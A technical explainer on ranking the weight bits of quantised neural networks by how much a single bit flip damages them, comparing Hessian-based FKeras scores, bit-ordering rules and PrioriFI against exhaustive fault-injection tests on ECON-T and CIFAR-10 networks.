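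In the toy loss, z = (1, 1, 1) gives the terms (6, 6, 0.8) and z = (1, −1, 1) gives (2, 2, 0.8). Their average is (4, 4, 0.8), the exact Hessian diagonal. A real network needs many more draws, because the noise in each estimated entry depends on all the off-diagonal entries in its row.

For the ECON-T network with 20,000 inputs, counting four forward passes per Hessian-vector product, the options cost roughly:

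| Calculation | Work | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Hθ, the FKeras score with every eigenpair | 1 product | 80,000 |
| Diagonal from 100 random vectors | 100 products | 8 million |
| Flipping every sign bit and measuring the damage | 2,120 tests | 42 million |
| Ten eigenpairs, 100 products each | 1,000 products | 80 million |

On a network this small, measuring every sign bit directly can take less computation than finding ten slowly converging eigenpairs. For larger networks, random vectors look like the best first choice, though the number needed depends on the network.

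### Scores from the gradient

The simplest alternative uses only first derivatives. FKeras offers a gradient score, which is the slope gⱼ for each weight. Although slopes are close to zero near a minimum, Weng and colleagues found that this score ranked bits almost as well as their Hessian score.

Rounding is one possible explanation. A chip's rounded weights differ from the nearest minimum by a small vector ε, and the gradient there is approximately Hε, where H is the Hessian. The FKeras score with all eigenpairs is Hθ, where θ is the vector of weights. Both multiply the Hessian by a vector that has little to do with bit flips, and both tend to be large for weights whose Hessian rows have large norms. *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) similarly describes gradients computed at rounded weights as probing the wall of a loss valley once training has settled into it. Nobody seems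 to have tested this explanation on the ECON-T network.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021) use a different first-order score in *HASHTAG*, a system that detects bit-flip attacks by storing short signatures of a few layers and checking them while the network runs. To choose the layers, they model an attack as flipping a weight's sign, from θⱼ to −θⱼ. The weight changes by −2θⱼ, so to first order the loss changes by −2θⱼgⱼ. They square this and drop the constant, which gives the score (θⱼgⱼ)². A layer's score is the average of its five highest weight scores.

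On ResNet-20, an image classifier, the two layers with the highest scores also received the most flips in 50 simulated attacks. The attack itself uses gradients, which weakens this as evidence for the score. At each step, it picks the bit with the largest gradient in each layer, measures the loss after flipping each candidate, and keeps the flip that raises the loss most. A gradient score should predict the choices of such an attack well, whether or not the attack finds the worst bits. The attack relies less on gradients than the score does, because it makes its final choice by measuring the loss.

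The HASHTAG score also doesn't fit two's complement, because it assumes that flipping the sign bit reverses the weight's sign. In the 4-bit format, flipping the sign bit of 0.125 gives −0.875, a change of 1, while reversing its sign would change it by only 0.25. For a weight of zero, the score is zero, but the flip changes the weight to −1. The sign-reversal model is accurate for floating-point numbers, where flipping the sign bit only reverses the sign.

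### Curvature scores in pruning and quantisation

Engineers used curvature to prune networks long before they used it to find dangerous bits. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from around 1990, removes the weights that should raise the loss least when deleted. Deleting weight j changes it by −θⱼ, so at a minimum of the loss, the Taylor estimate of the increase is Hⱼⱼθⱼ²/2. *Hessian Aware Pruning and Optimal Neural Implant* (2022) criticises the method for slowly removing weights one at a time, and instead scores groups of weights by combining their magnitude with the average Hessian trace.

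HAWQ, a family of quantisation methods, uses curvature to decide how many bits each layer needs. Layers with sharp curvature get more bits because rounding errors do more harm there. Weng and colleagues used HAWQ's second version to choose the bit widths for two other ECON-T networks, one larger and one smaller than the main design.

The same estimate covers all of these cases, and only the step changes:

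| What happens to the weight | Step | Curvature term |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-bit flip in 6-bit fixed-point | ±2 | 2Hⱼⱼ |
| Sign-bit flip in floating-point | −2θⱼ | 2Hⱼⱼθⱼ² |
| Pruning | −θⱼ | Hⱼⱼθⱼ²/2 |
| Rounding to 6 bits | at most 1/32 | at most Hⱼⱼ/2,048 |

The formula should contain the square of the trained weight when the step is proportional to that weight, but the weight doesn't appear in the formula for a fixed-point flip. Without its cross terms, the FKeras score is Hⱼⱼθⱼ, which contains the weight to the first power and so matches none of the rows.

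### Why a sign-bit flip may be too large for the estimate

The table also shows that bit flips can change weights far more than rounding, the setting in which curvature scores proved useful. A sign-bit flip moves a 6-bit weight 64 times as far as the largest possible rounding error. Rounding affects every weight at once, but even if all 2,120 ECON-T weights had the largest possible error, the weight vector would move a total distance of only 1.44, compared with 2 for a single sign-bit flip.

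*Understanding Quantization-Aware Training* shows that even rounding can move a network out of the low-loss region around its trained weights, as rounding to 2 bits quickly did to two image classifiers. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) reports a related effect in a language model, where stable performance at the trained weights did not predict performance a moderate distance away. Over the last 63,000 of the model's 143,000 training steps, its full-precision error changed little, but the extra error from rounding it to 4 bits grew from 14% to 517%.

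For a smooth loss, an exact formula shows what the Taylor estimate leaves out:

$$L(\theta + \Delta e_j) - L(\theta) = g_j\,\Delta + \Delta^2 \int_0^1 (1-t)\,H_{jj}(\theta + t\Delta e_j)\,dt.$$

The true damage depends on the curvature along the path from the old weight to the new one, with curvature near the start counting more. If the curvature is constant, the integral equals Hⱼⱼ/2 and the estimate is exact. Otherwise, the estimate can be too high or too low.

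ReLU units can cause both errors. Suppose a network has one weight w, an input of 1, the output ReLU(w) and a squared-error loss, with w stored in the 4-bit format. If the target is 0.5 and training has found w = 0.5, the curvature is 2, so the estimated damage from a sign-bit flip is 1. The flip changes w to −0.5, but ReLU outputs 0 instead of −0.5, so the loss actually rises by only 0.25.

Now suppose the target is 0 and w = −0.25. The unit is off, so the slope and the curvature are both zero, and so is every score described above. Flipping the sign bit changes w to 0.75 and raises the loss by 0.56. That is more than twice the increase from the first flip, but the estimate ranks this flip last. Averaging over many inputs makes this error less extreme, since most units are on for some of them, but a dangerous bit can still get a low score if its unit is rarely on.

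Exponent flips in float32 produce far larger steps still. Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, tested whether training methods that favour flat loss surfaces protect a float32 network from bit flips. They counted the weights in which a single flip could cut accuracy by more than 10%, using a digit classifier with 21,840 weights:

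| Training method | Weights with such a flip |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10,544 |
| AdaHessian | 10,473 |
| SAM | 10,621 |
| HERO | 10,274 |
| Their own, which penalises curvature | 8,482 |

HERO is the most informative comparison because it was designed to protect networks against small, bounded changes to the weights, yet it barely helped. The results for AdaHessian and SAM are less informative because, on the same digit dataset, neither method lowered the average Hessian trace below that of ordinary training, so those networks weren't measurably flatter. Pranto and colleagues' own method lowered the average trace from about 124 to 87, although the values varied widely, and reduced the number of vulnerable weights by a fifth. Curvature therefore seems to be loosely connected to damage, even from float32 flips.

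A ranking can be correct even when the estimates behind it are poor. If every estimate were four times too high, the weights would still be in the right order. Errors can change the order only when the estimates for different weights are off by different factors, as in the two ReLU examples. An engineer can check for this by flipping 200 randomly chosen sign bits one at a time and comparing the measured increases in loss with the estimates, which takes less than a tenth of the computation needed to test all 2,120. If the two orders disagree even though the eigenpairs have converged and the diagonal is accurate, the flips probably change the weights too much for curvature at the trained weights to predict the increases in loss well.

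## Ordering the bits, from weight scores to a bit list

A weight score ranks weights, but the stress test flips individual bits, and each weight has several. An engineer therefore needs a rule for combining the bits of different weights into one list. The choice of rule greatly affects which bits come first. With the same scores, one obvious rule fills the first 960 places of ECON-T's list with the sign bits of 960 weights, while another fills them with all six bits of 160 weights.

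### Bit-first and weight-first order

In FKeras, Weng and colleagues list the bits in bit-first order: every weight's MSB, sorted by weight score, then the second most significant bits in the same order of weights, and so on down to the LSBs. Weight-first order instead lists all the bits of the top-scoring weight, from MSB to LSB, then all the bits of the next weight.

The toy loss from the previous sections has three weights in a 4-bit format, with curvatures of 4, 4 and 0.8. Call each weight's bits a, b, c and d, from the sign bit to the LSB, so that 2a is the sign bit of weight 2. Half the curvature times the squared step gives the exact rise in loss from each single flip:

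| Bit (place value) | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (−1) | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| b (1/2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| c (1/4) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| d (1/8) | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.006 |

With the curvatures as weight scores, bit-first order reads this table row by row and weight-first order reads it column by column:

- Bit-first: 1a, 2a, 3a, 1b, 2b, 3b, 1c, 2c, 3c, 1d, 2d, 3d
- Weight-first: 1a, 1b, 1c, 1d, 2a, 2b, 2c, 2d, 3a, 3b, 3c, 3d

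Weights 1 and 2 tie, so the lower number goes first. The FKeras score with all three eigenpairs ranks weight 3 above weight 2, so its bit-first list would begin 1a, 3a, 2a.

Weight-first order ranks the bits badly here. Its fourth entry raises the loss by 0.03 and its fifth raises it by 2. The order would be right only if the LSB of each weight did more harm than the sign bit of the next weight in the ranking. In the 6-bit ECON-T format, the sign bit's step is 32 times the LSB's, so each weight would need more than 32² = 1,024 times the curvature of the next one. A network with 2,120 weights can't come close to meeting that condition throughout the ranking.

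Baldi and colleagues may have used either order in their 2025 study of sensing networks. They say they sort the weights by score and then sort the bits of each weight from MSB to LSB, which reads as weight-first. But they also say they adopt the FKeras method, which is bit-first, and Weng is a co-author of both papers. Their description of the sorting may be a loose account of the FKeras code.

The order matters for their results because they flip only the five top-ranked bits, in networks with 3 to 12 bits per weight. Bit-first order selects the sign bits of five different weights, while weight-first order selects bits from a single weight if weights have five or more bits, and from two weights if they have three or four. Anyone comparing results with theirs would first have to establish which order they used, since flips within one weight can partly cancel.

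### Where strict bit-first order goes wrong

Bit-first order makes a smaller mistake in the toy example. It puts 3a, which raises the loss by 0.4, ahead of 1b and 2b, which each raise it by 0.5.

Moving down one bit position halves the step, which divides the curvature term by four. Flipping one weight's second bit therefore does more harm than flipping another weight's sign bit when the first weight has more than four times the curvature. Weights 1 and 2 have five times the curvature of weight 3, so their second bits rank above its sign bit. For a quadratic loss with zero gradient at the current weights, strict bit-first order is correct only if the largest curvature in the network is at most four times the smallest.

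Trained networks are unlikely to meet that condition. In the 6-bit ECON-T network, the second bit of the top-ranked weight comes 2,121st in the bit-first list, after the sign bits of all 2,120 weights. If the top-ranked weight had a thousand times the curvature of the bottom-ranked weight, five of its six bits should come before the bottom-ranked weight's sign bit.

The measurements from this network show the same problem. Weng and colleagues found that flips in the 180 convolutional weights generally did more harm than flips in the dense layer, where flips in many weights added no error. Flipping some second bits raised the EMD more than flipping some sign bits, and flipping some third bits did more harm than flipping bits in both higher positions.

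The problem is even clearer in ECON-T Large, a bigger network for the same job. It has 8,992 weights and 61,344 weight bits. Only 6.55% of those bits, or about 4,018, are sensitive, meaning that flipping one of them alone raises the error above the fault-free error. The bit-first list starts with the 8,992 sign bits, at least 4,974 of which are not sensitive. The list still places all of these ahead of every second and third bit, although some second and third bits are sensitive.

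Weng and colleagues acknowledge this. They call their order "not ideal" and say that mixing bits of different significance would give a better ranking, but they leave that for future work. They say that going from MSB to LSB still works well as a first-order approximation.

### Mixing the positions by step² × curvature

The estimate from the previous section already shows how to mix them. For bit b of weight j, with place value p_b, the curvature term is

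$$\text{estimated damage}_{jb} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,H_{jj}\,p_b^2.$$

Sorting all the bits by this number gives the mixed order. For ECON-T this means sorting 12,720 numbers, which takes almost no time. In the toy example the list becomes 1a, 2a, 1b, 2b, 3a, 1c, 2c, 3b, 1d, 2d, 3c, 3d, which matches the true order of damage.

Some evidence suggests that squaring the step is about right on average. Weng and colleagues added up the absolute changes in EMD from their single-bit tests of the 6-bit ECON-T network. The sign bits contributed 40.91 of the total 57.37, or 71%. Their share would be 75% if damage grew with the square of the step, and 51% if it grew in proportion to the step. This supports the spacing of scores between bit positions, but it doesn't test whether the curvatures put the weights in the right order.

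The mixed order also requires the sizes of the weight scores to be proportional to damage, whereas bit-first order uses only the ranking of the weights. The Hessian diagonal meets this requirement to the extent that the quadratic approximation holds, but the FKeras score doesn't because of its cancellations.

In the toy example, the FKeras scores with three eigenpairs are 1.5, 0 and 0.6. Multiplying them by the squared steps gives zero for every bit of weight 2, so its sign bit ranks below the LSBs of the other two weights, even though flipping it raises the loss by 2. Bit-first order with the same scores puts that sign bit third. Keeping the sign bits together limits how far a bad score can push a dangerous bit down the list, which is probably the best argument for bit-first order.

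Estimating the diagonal from too few eigenpairs can cause the same problem. With r = 2, the estimated curvatures are 4, 4 and 0, so the mixed order puts every bit of weight 3 last. Moderate errors are much less serious. Overestimating a weight's curvature by a factor of four moves its bits up by the equivalent of one bit position, and an error of a factor of two shifts them by half a position. An engineer can avoid the worst failures by estimating the diagonal with random vectors and giving every weight a small minimum curvature.

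The engineer can also check whether the estimate is equally accurate at every bit position. It could be accurate for LSBs but four times too high for sign bits, because flipping a sign bit moves the weight so far. The mixed order would then rank all the sign bits too high against the other bits, even if it ordered them correctly among themselves. Flipping 50 random bits at each of the six positions, one at a time, would show this in 300 tests, about 2.4% of an exhaustive search. The engineer can then multiply the estimates at each position by the average ratio of measured to estimated damage there.

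### Layers with different number formats

So far, every weight has had the same format. When formats differ between layers, the same bit position can represent different step sizes, so bit-first order needs more care.

ECON-T Large has 5-bit weights in its convolutional layer and 7-bit weights in its dense layer. If both layers have one integer bit, the sign bit has place value −2 in each, and the positions match when the program counts from the top. The 7-bit weights have two extra fraction bits at the end. If the program counts from the LSB, it pairs the 5-bit sign bit, whose step is 2, with the third-highest bit of a 7-bit weight, whose step is 1/2.

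Different numbers of integer bits cause a problem even when the program counts from the top. Weng and colleagues say that their ECON-T networks use between one and three integer bits after the sign bit. Suppose that a 5-bit layer has one integer bit and a 7-bit layer has three:

| Position from the top | 5-bit place value | 7-bit place value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign bit | −2 | −8 |
| Second | 1 | 4 |
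| Third | 1/2 | 2 |
| Fourth | 1/4 | 1 |
| Fifth | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Sixth | none | 1/4 |
| Seventh | none | 1/8 |

At equal curvature, flipping the sign bit of a 7-bit weight does 16 times as much harm as flipping the sign bit of a 5-bit weight. Flipping the 7-bit weight's third-highest bit does as much harm as flipping the 5-bit weight's sign bit. Bit-first order ignores both relationships, while the mixed order accounts for them without any change because it uses each bit's place value rather than its position.

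The same difference can be easy to miss in integer formats. These store each weight as a whole number, which the network multiplies by a scale factor to get the weight's real value. If one layer has a scale factor of 0.01 and another has 0.04, flipping the same bit changes a weight four times as much in the second layer, even though both layers use the same number of bits per weight. The step in the formula therefore has to be the change in the real value.

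Ranking bits by curvature alone doesn't correct for the scale of the weights. In a ReLU network, doubling all the weights and biases of one layer and halving the weights of the next leaves the output unchanged. If the scale factors change along with the weights, the chip stores the same weight bits and each flip does the same harm as before. But the curvatures of the doubled weights fall to a quarter of their previous values and those of the halved weights rise fourfold, so a ranking by curvature alone shifts one layer relative to the other by a factor of sixteen. Step² × curvature stays the same for every one of those bits.

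### When a higher bit does less harm

All these orders rely to some degree on monotonicity, the assumption that flipping a higher bit does at least as much harm as flipping a lower one. *PrioriFI* (Weng, Meza and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms of this assumption. Monotonicity within a weight means that flipping the sign bit does at least as much harm as flipping the second bit, and so on down. The between-weights form extends this across weights, so that flipping any sign bit does at least as much harm as flipping any second bit, even one in another weight.

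Bit-first order assumes both kinds of monotonicity, while weight-first order and the mixed order assume only monotonicity within a weight. BinFI, an earlier fault-injection method, also relies on monotonicity within a weight. But Weng and colleagues report many exceptions to monotonicity, which they attribute to later operations in the network that mask the fault.

The ReLU function is their example. Take the one-weight ReLU network from the previous section, but with both the weight and the target at 0.25. The curvature is still 2, so the estimated damage is just the squared step:

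| Flipped bit | New weight | Output | Estimated rise in loss | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 1/8 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |

The estimate is exact for the three lower bits but sixteen times too high for the sign bit. Flipping the sign bit moves the weight twice as far as flipping the second bit but does only a quarter of the damage, because the ReLU turns −0.75 into 0. None of the orders above would put the second bit first.

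The direction of the flip decides whether this can happen. If a unit's inputs are all positive or zero, as they are after an earlier ReLU, lowering a weight can at most reduce the unit's output to zero, while raising a weight can increase the output much further. A sign-bit flip lowers a positive weight and raises a negative one, so one might expect the sign bits of negative weights to be more dangerous in such a layer. The FKeras ordering rule does not consider the flip's direction. Quantised activations also limit the increase, because formats such as 8-bit integers clip any value outside their range, as Weng and colleagues point out in the FKeras paper.

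A leftover slope can also break monotonicity within a weight, even without a ReLU. Suppose that the slope of the loss for a weight is g, with g positive, and its curvature is H. Flipping a bit with place value p lowers the weight, while flipping the next bit down raises it by p/2. The two changes in loss are approximately

$$-gp + \tfrac{1}{2}Hp^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}gp + \tfrac{1}{8}Hp^2.$$

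The lower bit does more harm when the slope g is greater than Hp/4. For ECON-T's sign bit and second bit, g would have to exceed H/2, which is unlikely in a well-trained network. For the last two bits, a slope above H/32 is enough. Exceptions caused by slope should therefore be most common among the bits that do the least harm. The ReLU exceptions are more serious for a list meant to find the worst bits, because a ReLU can mask the largest changes.

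Adding the slope term to the mixed order catches some of these cases. The program has to look up each stored bit to see which way the flip would move the weight, but this takes very little time. *TreeFI* (2026), a method for estimating failure rates accurately with fewer injections in a random-sampling study, also uses the stored value, because flips at the same bit position can have very different effects depending on that value. For each layer and bit position, it uses a regression tree to split the values into ranges within which flips behave similarly, and then samples from each range. These ranges might also help to correct a list of the worst bits, though *TreeFI* was not designed to produce one.

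### PrioriFI: reordering the list during testing

Another way to deal with exceptions is to measure some of the damage and use the results. Weng and colleagues presented PrioriFI at the FastML meeting in Zurich in September 2025 as a way to do this. It works in three steps:

1. Rank the weights by their Hessian scores.
2. Put the bits in FKeras's bit-first order as a starting list.
3. Flip a bit, measure the effect, and use the results so far to choose the next bit to flip.

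In the talk's abstract, Weng and colleagues describe the choice as focusing on the bits likely to be the next most sensitive. A simple rule of this kind, though not necessarily the one they use, would predict that each bit does a quarter of the damage measured for the next higher bit of the same weight. In the toy example, the program would test the three sign bits first and measure 2, 2 and 0.4. It would then correctly predict 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 for the second bits and test the remaining bits in the right order, so only 3a would be out of place.

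This rule would do badly on the ReLU example. Flipping the sign bit raises the loss by only 0.0625, so the rule would predict an increase of 0.016 for the second bit, but the actual increase is 0.25. To catch such exceptions, a rule also has to use results from other weights, such as repeated cases in the same layer where flipping the second bit raises the loss more than flipping the sign bit.

The PrioriFI slides report how much sooner each order reaches half of the sensitive bits than a random order does. They also give each network a monotonicity score, where +1 means perfectly monotonic, 0 means monotonic and non-monotonic behaviour are equally common, and −1 means perfectly non-monotonic.

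| Network | Monotonicity score | Speed-up, fixed Hessian order | Speed-up, PrioriFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECON-T-L | 0.32 | 22.7× | 37.5× |
| SmartPixel-L | 0.25 | 4.2× | 6.0× |
| CIFAR-10-L | 0.40 | 7.0× | 6.7× |

The score may be the share of comparisons that are monotonic minus the share that aren't, which would fit the three reference points. In that case, monotonicity holds in 66%, 62.5% and 70% of comparisons respectively, so assuming it would be useful but wrong roughly a third of the time.

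Reordering made the search 65% faster than the fixed list on ECON-T-L and 43% faster on SmartPixel-L, but about 4% slower on CIFAR-10-L, an image classifier. CIFAR-10-L is the most monotonic of the three, so its fixed list may have needed less correction. But ECON-T-L gained more than SmartPixel-L despite being more monotonic, and three networks are too few to establish a trend.

The speed-ups are also too large to be consistent with the sensitive-bit counts in the FKeras paper. To find half of the sensitive bits, a random order tests about half of all the bits, while a perfect order tests only half of the sensitive ones. The largest possible speed-up is therefore the total number of bits divided by the number of sensitive bits. For ECON-T Large, where 6.55% of the bits are sensitive, this limit is 15.3, and even the fixed Hessian order's speed-up of 22.7 exceeds it. For the CIFAR-10 classifier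 in FKeras, where 82.72% of the bits are sensitive, the limit is 1.2.

The PrioriFI results must therefore use different networks, a narrower definition of a sensitive bit, or another measure of success. A narrower definition seems likely, since the slides describe high sensitivity as an EMD far above the original. A speed-up of 37.5 would require at most 2.7% of the bits to count as sensitive. Comparing PrioriFI with the fixed Hessian order still makes sense if both use the same definition, but combining these speed-ups with the FKeras percentages would be misleading.

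The slides also compare the area under the curve of cumulative error with the area for a perfect order. The values, apparently for PrioriFI, are 0.96 for ECON-T-L, 0.97 for SmartPixel-L and 0.93 for CIFAR-10-L. A random order would score about 0.5. A list could score well even with some of the worst bits a few hundred places too low, because once most of the harmful bits are counted, its curve stays close to the perfect one through the many harmless bits that follow.

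Unlike the fixed list, PrioriFI requires injections to identify the top k bits. To choose the top 960 bits for ECON-T, an engineer would have to test at least that many, or 7.5% of the exhaustive search, and probably more to be confident of not missing any. The engineer could then sort the tested bits by measured damage instead of an estimate. Choosing each bit from earlier results also makes it harder to run many tests in parallel, although choosing bits in batches would reduce the problem.

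SliceFI, a tool by mostly the same group, reduces the time per test instead. Meza, Weng and colleagues (2025) divide a network into slices by layer and store each slice's expected output. After a flip, the tool recomputes only the affected slice and estimates the bit's sensitivity from how much that slice's output changes. Because the tool doesn't run the rest of the network, it can't directly measure masking by later layers. A flip that greatly changes its slice's output could get a high estimate even if a later ReLU removes the change completely.

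## Checking the ranking against exhaustive single-bit tests

To check a ranking completely, an engineer must flip every bit, one at a time, and measure the damage. Meza and colleagues call such campaigns extremely time-consuming, and they are impractical for a large network. The engineer can instead run one on a small network of the same kind to judge how far to trust the ranking before using it on the large one.

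### Building the oracle ranking

The campaign produces the oracle ranking, which is the true order of the bits by the damage each does alone:

1. Choose a set of inputs and record the network's error on them without faults.
2. Flip one bit, run all the inputs again and record the change in error.
3. Restore the bit and move on to the next.
4. Sort the bits by the recorded change, largest first.

Every flip should be tested on the same inputs, so that chance differences between inputs can't reorder the bits. The oracle ranking from these tests still depends on which inputs the engineer chose. To measure this, the engineer can build the oracle separately on two halves of the data and compare the two orders. Their agreement is a rough ceiling on how well any other ranking can be expected to match the oracle.

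Weng and colleagues built oracles for four networks:

| Network | Layers | Bits per weight | Weight bits | Sensitive bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECON-T Small | two dense | 8 | 10,240 | 100% |
| ECON-T Medium | one convolutional, one dense | 6 | 12,720 | 63.5% |
| ECON-T Large | one convolutional, one dense | 5 and 7 | 61,344 | 6.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | five convolutional | 8 | 459,520 | 82.72% |

ECON-T Medium is the 6-bit network from the earlier sections. The manuscript's text lists 180 convolutional and 1,940 dense weights for this network, but the layer diagram shows 72 and 2,048. The diagram's count of 72 matches eight 3 × 3 filters, so comparisons between "the first 180 weights" and the rest may not separate convolutional weights from dense ones.

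The CIFAR-10 network sorts small photographs into ten classes and classifies 83.1% of the test images correctly. The developers of hls4ml, a tool that turns neural networks into chip designs, created it and entered it in a benchmark for small devices.

For the ECON-T networks, a bit is sensitive if flipping it raises the average EMD over 20,000 validation inputs above the fault-free value. For CIFAR-10, Weng and colleagues kept only the 8,313 test images that the intact network classified correctly, and called a bit sensitive if flipping it made the network misclassify any of them. Neither definition has a tolerance, so a bit whose flip causes a single misclassification or a tiny rise in EMD counts as sensitive, as does one whose flip ruins the network's output. The CIFAR-10 count also ignores images that a flip corrects, so it overstates the net loss of accuracy.

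### Network size and the share of sensitive bits

The share of sensitive bits falls steeply as the ECON-T networks grow. The large network is also more accurate than the medium one, with a fault-free EMD of 0.807 compared with 1.10. Weng and colleagues suggest that designers may have to choose between a larger network that needs little protection and a smaller one that needs protection throughout.

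Three networks are weak evidence for a trend, especially as they also differ in layer types and bit widths. The CIFAR-10 network is much larger than any of them, and 82.72% of its bits are sensitive, though by a different definition. *Fault Tolerance in Quantized and Pruned Convolutional Neural Networks*, which presents the fault-injection tool SFI4NN, offers some support for the trend, as the networks it covers became more sensitive when they were pruned more aggressively.

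The share of sensitive bits is also a poor measure of how much radiation would hurt a network. If radiation hits every bit equally often, the expected damage from isolated flips is proportional to the sum of the damage from flipping each bit. That sum, measured in EMD, is 57.37 for ECON-T Medium. In the charts of Weng and colleagues, it is roughly 500 for the small network and between 80 and 90 for the large one. Radiation would therefore damage the large network more than the medium one, even though only one in fifteen of the large network's bits is sensitive. The large network has nearly five times as many bits, and its sensitive bits do more harm on average.

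### Three measures and what they reward

With the oracle in hand, an engineer can compare a ranked list with it in several ways. Spearman's rank correlation compares every bit's place in the list with its place in the oracle. If no bits tie, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_b d_b^2}{N(N^2-1)},$$

where N is the number of bits and d_b is the difference between bit b's two places. A perfect list scores 1 and a random one about 0. A mistake of a hundred places counts the same among the harmless bits as among the worst.

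Cumulative error adds up the oracle's damage figures in the order of the list. A list scores well if it puts the most damaging bits early, and misordering harmless bits barely affects the score. The charts label the horizontal axis "number of bits flipped", which is easy to misread as the number flipped together. Each bit was flipped alone in an otherwise intact network, and the curve adds up the separate results.

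The third measure is how far down the list one must go to include all of the worst 1% of bits. Because it requires every one of these bits, a single badly misplaced bit determines the result.

The toy loss with three 4-bit weights shows that these measures can disagree. Its two worst bits are the sign bits of weights 1 and 2, which each raise the loss by 2. If the lower weight number goes first in a tie, the orders from the last section score as follows:

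| Order | Spearman | Summed damage of the first two bits | Places needed for the two worst bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.00 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Bit-first, sorted by curvature | 0.94 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Bit-first, sorted by FKeras score | 0.85 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Weight-first, sorted by curvature | 0.75 | 2.5 | 5 |

Weight-first order is the worst of the lists by two measures, yet it slightly beats the FKeras order on summed damage after two bits.

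### Rank correlation

Weng and colleagues compared their Hessian order with three others. One was random. Another, the gradient order, replaces the Hessian score with the slope but is otherwise the same. The third, plain MSB-to-LSB order, takes the bit positions in turn and leaves the weights in the order in which the software stores them, layer by layer. The random lists all scored close to zero. The others scored:

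| Network | All bits: plain | All bits: gradient | All bits: Hessian | MSBs: plain | MSBs: gradient | MSBs: Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECON-T Small | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| ECON-T Medium | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| ECON-T Large | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

Over all bits, the Hessian barely improves the correlation over the plain order, but this correlation is a weak test of the weight scores. All three lists group the bits by position, so most of a bit's rank comes from its group. With m groups of equal size, the order inside the groups can contribute at most 1/m to the correlation, which is one sixth for ECON-T Medium.

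The figures for the separate bit positions bear this out:

| Bit position | Medium: plain | Medium: gradient | Medium: Hessian | CIFAR-10: plain | CIFAR-10: Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSB | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Second | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Third | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Fourth | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Fifth | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
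| Sixth | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Seventh | – | – | – | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Eighth | – | – | – | 0.80 | 0.62 |

On ECON-T Medium, the correlations within each of the six bit positions average 0.44 for the Hessian order and 0.18 for the plain order. The gap over all bits, between 0.61 and 0.57, is only about a sixth as large. A weight score is therefore better judged by its correlation within one bit position, and for a worst-case test the MSBs matter most.

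By that standard, the Hessian score works well on the ECON-T networks. On CIFAR-10, it is barely better than the order in which the software stores the weights, and it is worse for the three lowest bit positions. The weights are stored in order from input to output, so stored order's correlation of 0.68 to 0.80 on CIFAR-10 suggests that flips in early layers do more harm there. On ECON-T Small, the correlation has the opposite sign, which suggests that the second layer is more fragile. Layer position can be a strong predictor and requires no computation, so an engineer should check that a curvature score beats it in the network being tested.

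The manuscript's chart gives 0.75 for the Hessian on ECON-T Medium's most significant bits, but its text gives 0.508. The chart's figure seems more likely, because the text also reports that the Hessian did better than the gradient on the most significant bits, and the gradient's figure is 0.67. The number is worth checking against the 2024 journal version before it is quoted.

The correlations over all bits raise another problem on ECON-T Large, where 93.45% of the bits are not sensitive. If flipping those bits changed nothing, they would all tie for last place. Under the usual treatment, which gives tied bits their average rank, no list that puts every bit in a place of its own could score above

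$$\sqrt{1 - 0.9345^3} \approx 0.43.$$

Weng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55. Either they broke the ties differently, or many "insensitive" flips do change the EMD, presumably by lowering it. The second explanation is plausible because their oracle sorts by the absolute change in EMD, so it would rank a flip that improves the network alongside one that damages it equally. Elsewhere they describe sensitive bits as those with a nonzero change, which is a different definition whenever a flip lowers the EMD. In both cases, the correlation partly depends on how the list orders harmless bits. Sorting the oracle by signed change and computing the correlation over only the harmful bits would avoid this.

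Each network also has only one set of results. An exhaustive test has no sampling error in the choice of bits, but retraining the same design would give different weights, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods mean little.

### Cumulative error

On ECON-T Medium, the Hessian and gradient orders both beat the plain order on cumulative error, and random order comes last. The Hessian order is ahead of the gradient order over the first 2,120 bits, and the two are about equal after that.

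The bit-first rule explains part of this pattern. After 2,120 places, every bit-first list contains the same sign bits and so has the same total, 40.91 out of 57.37. The totals are equal again after each further 2,120 bits, so the lists can differ only in how quickly their totals rise between those points.

The gap between the random order and the oracle shows how much a good ranking could improve on a random one. The gap is narrowest on ECON-T Small, where flipping any bit does some harm, and widest on ECON-T Large, where a few bits account for nearly all the harm. On CIFAR-10 the oracle's curve rises steeply and then has a long tail, and the Hessian order generally follows it most closely.

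### Capturing all of the worst 1%

The hardest test on ECON-T Medium is to find all of the worst 1% of the sensitive bits, about 81 bits. The oracle ranking includes them all in the first 0.6% of its list, while the Hessian ranking takes about 18%, or roughly 2,290 bits. A random ranking would take about 99% on average, because the last of the 81 would almost certainly be near the end.

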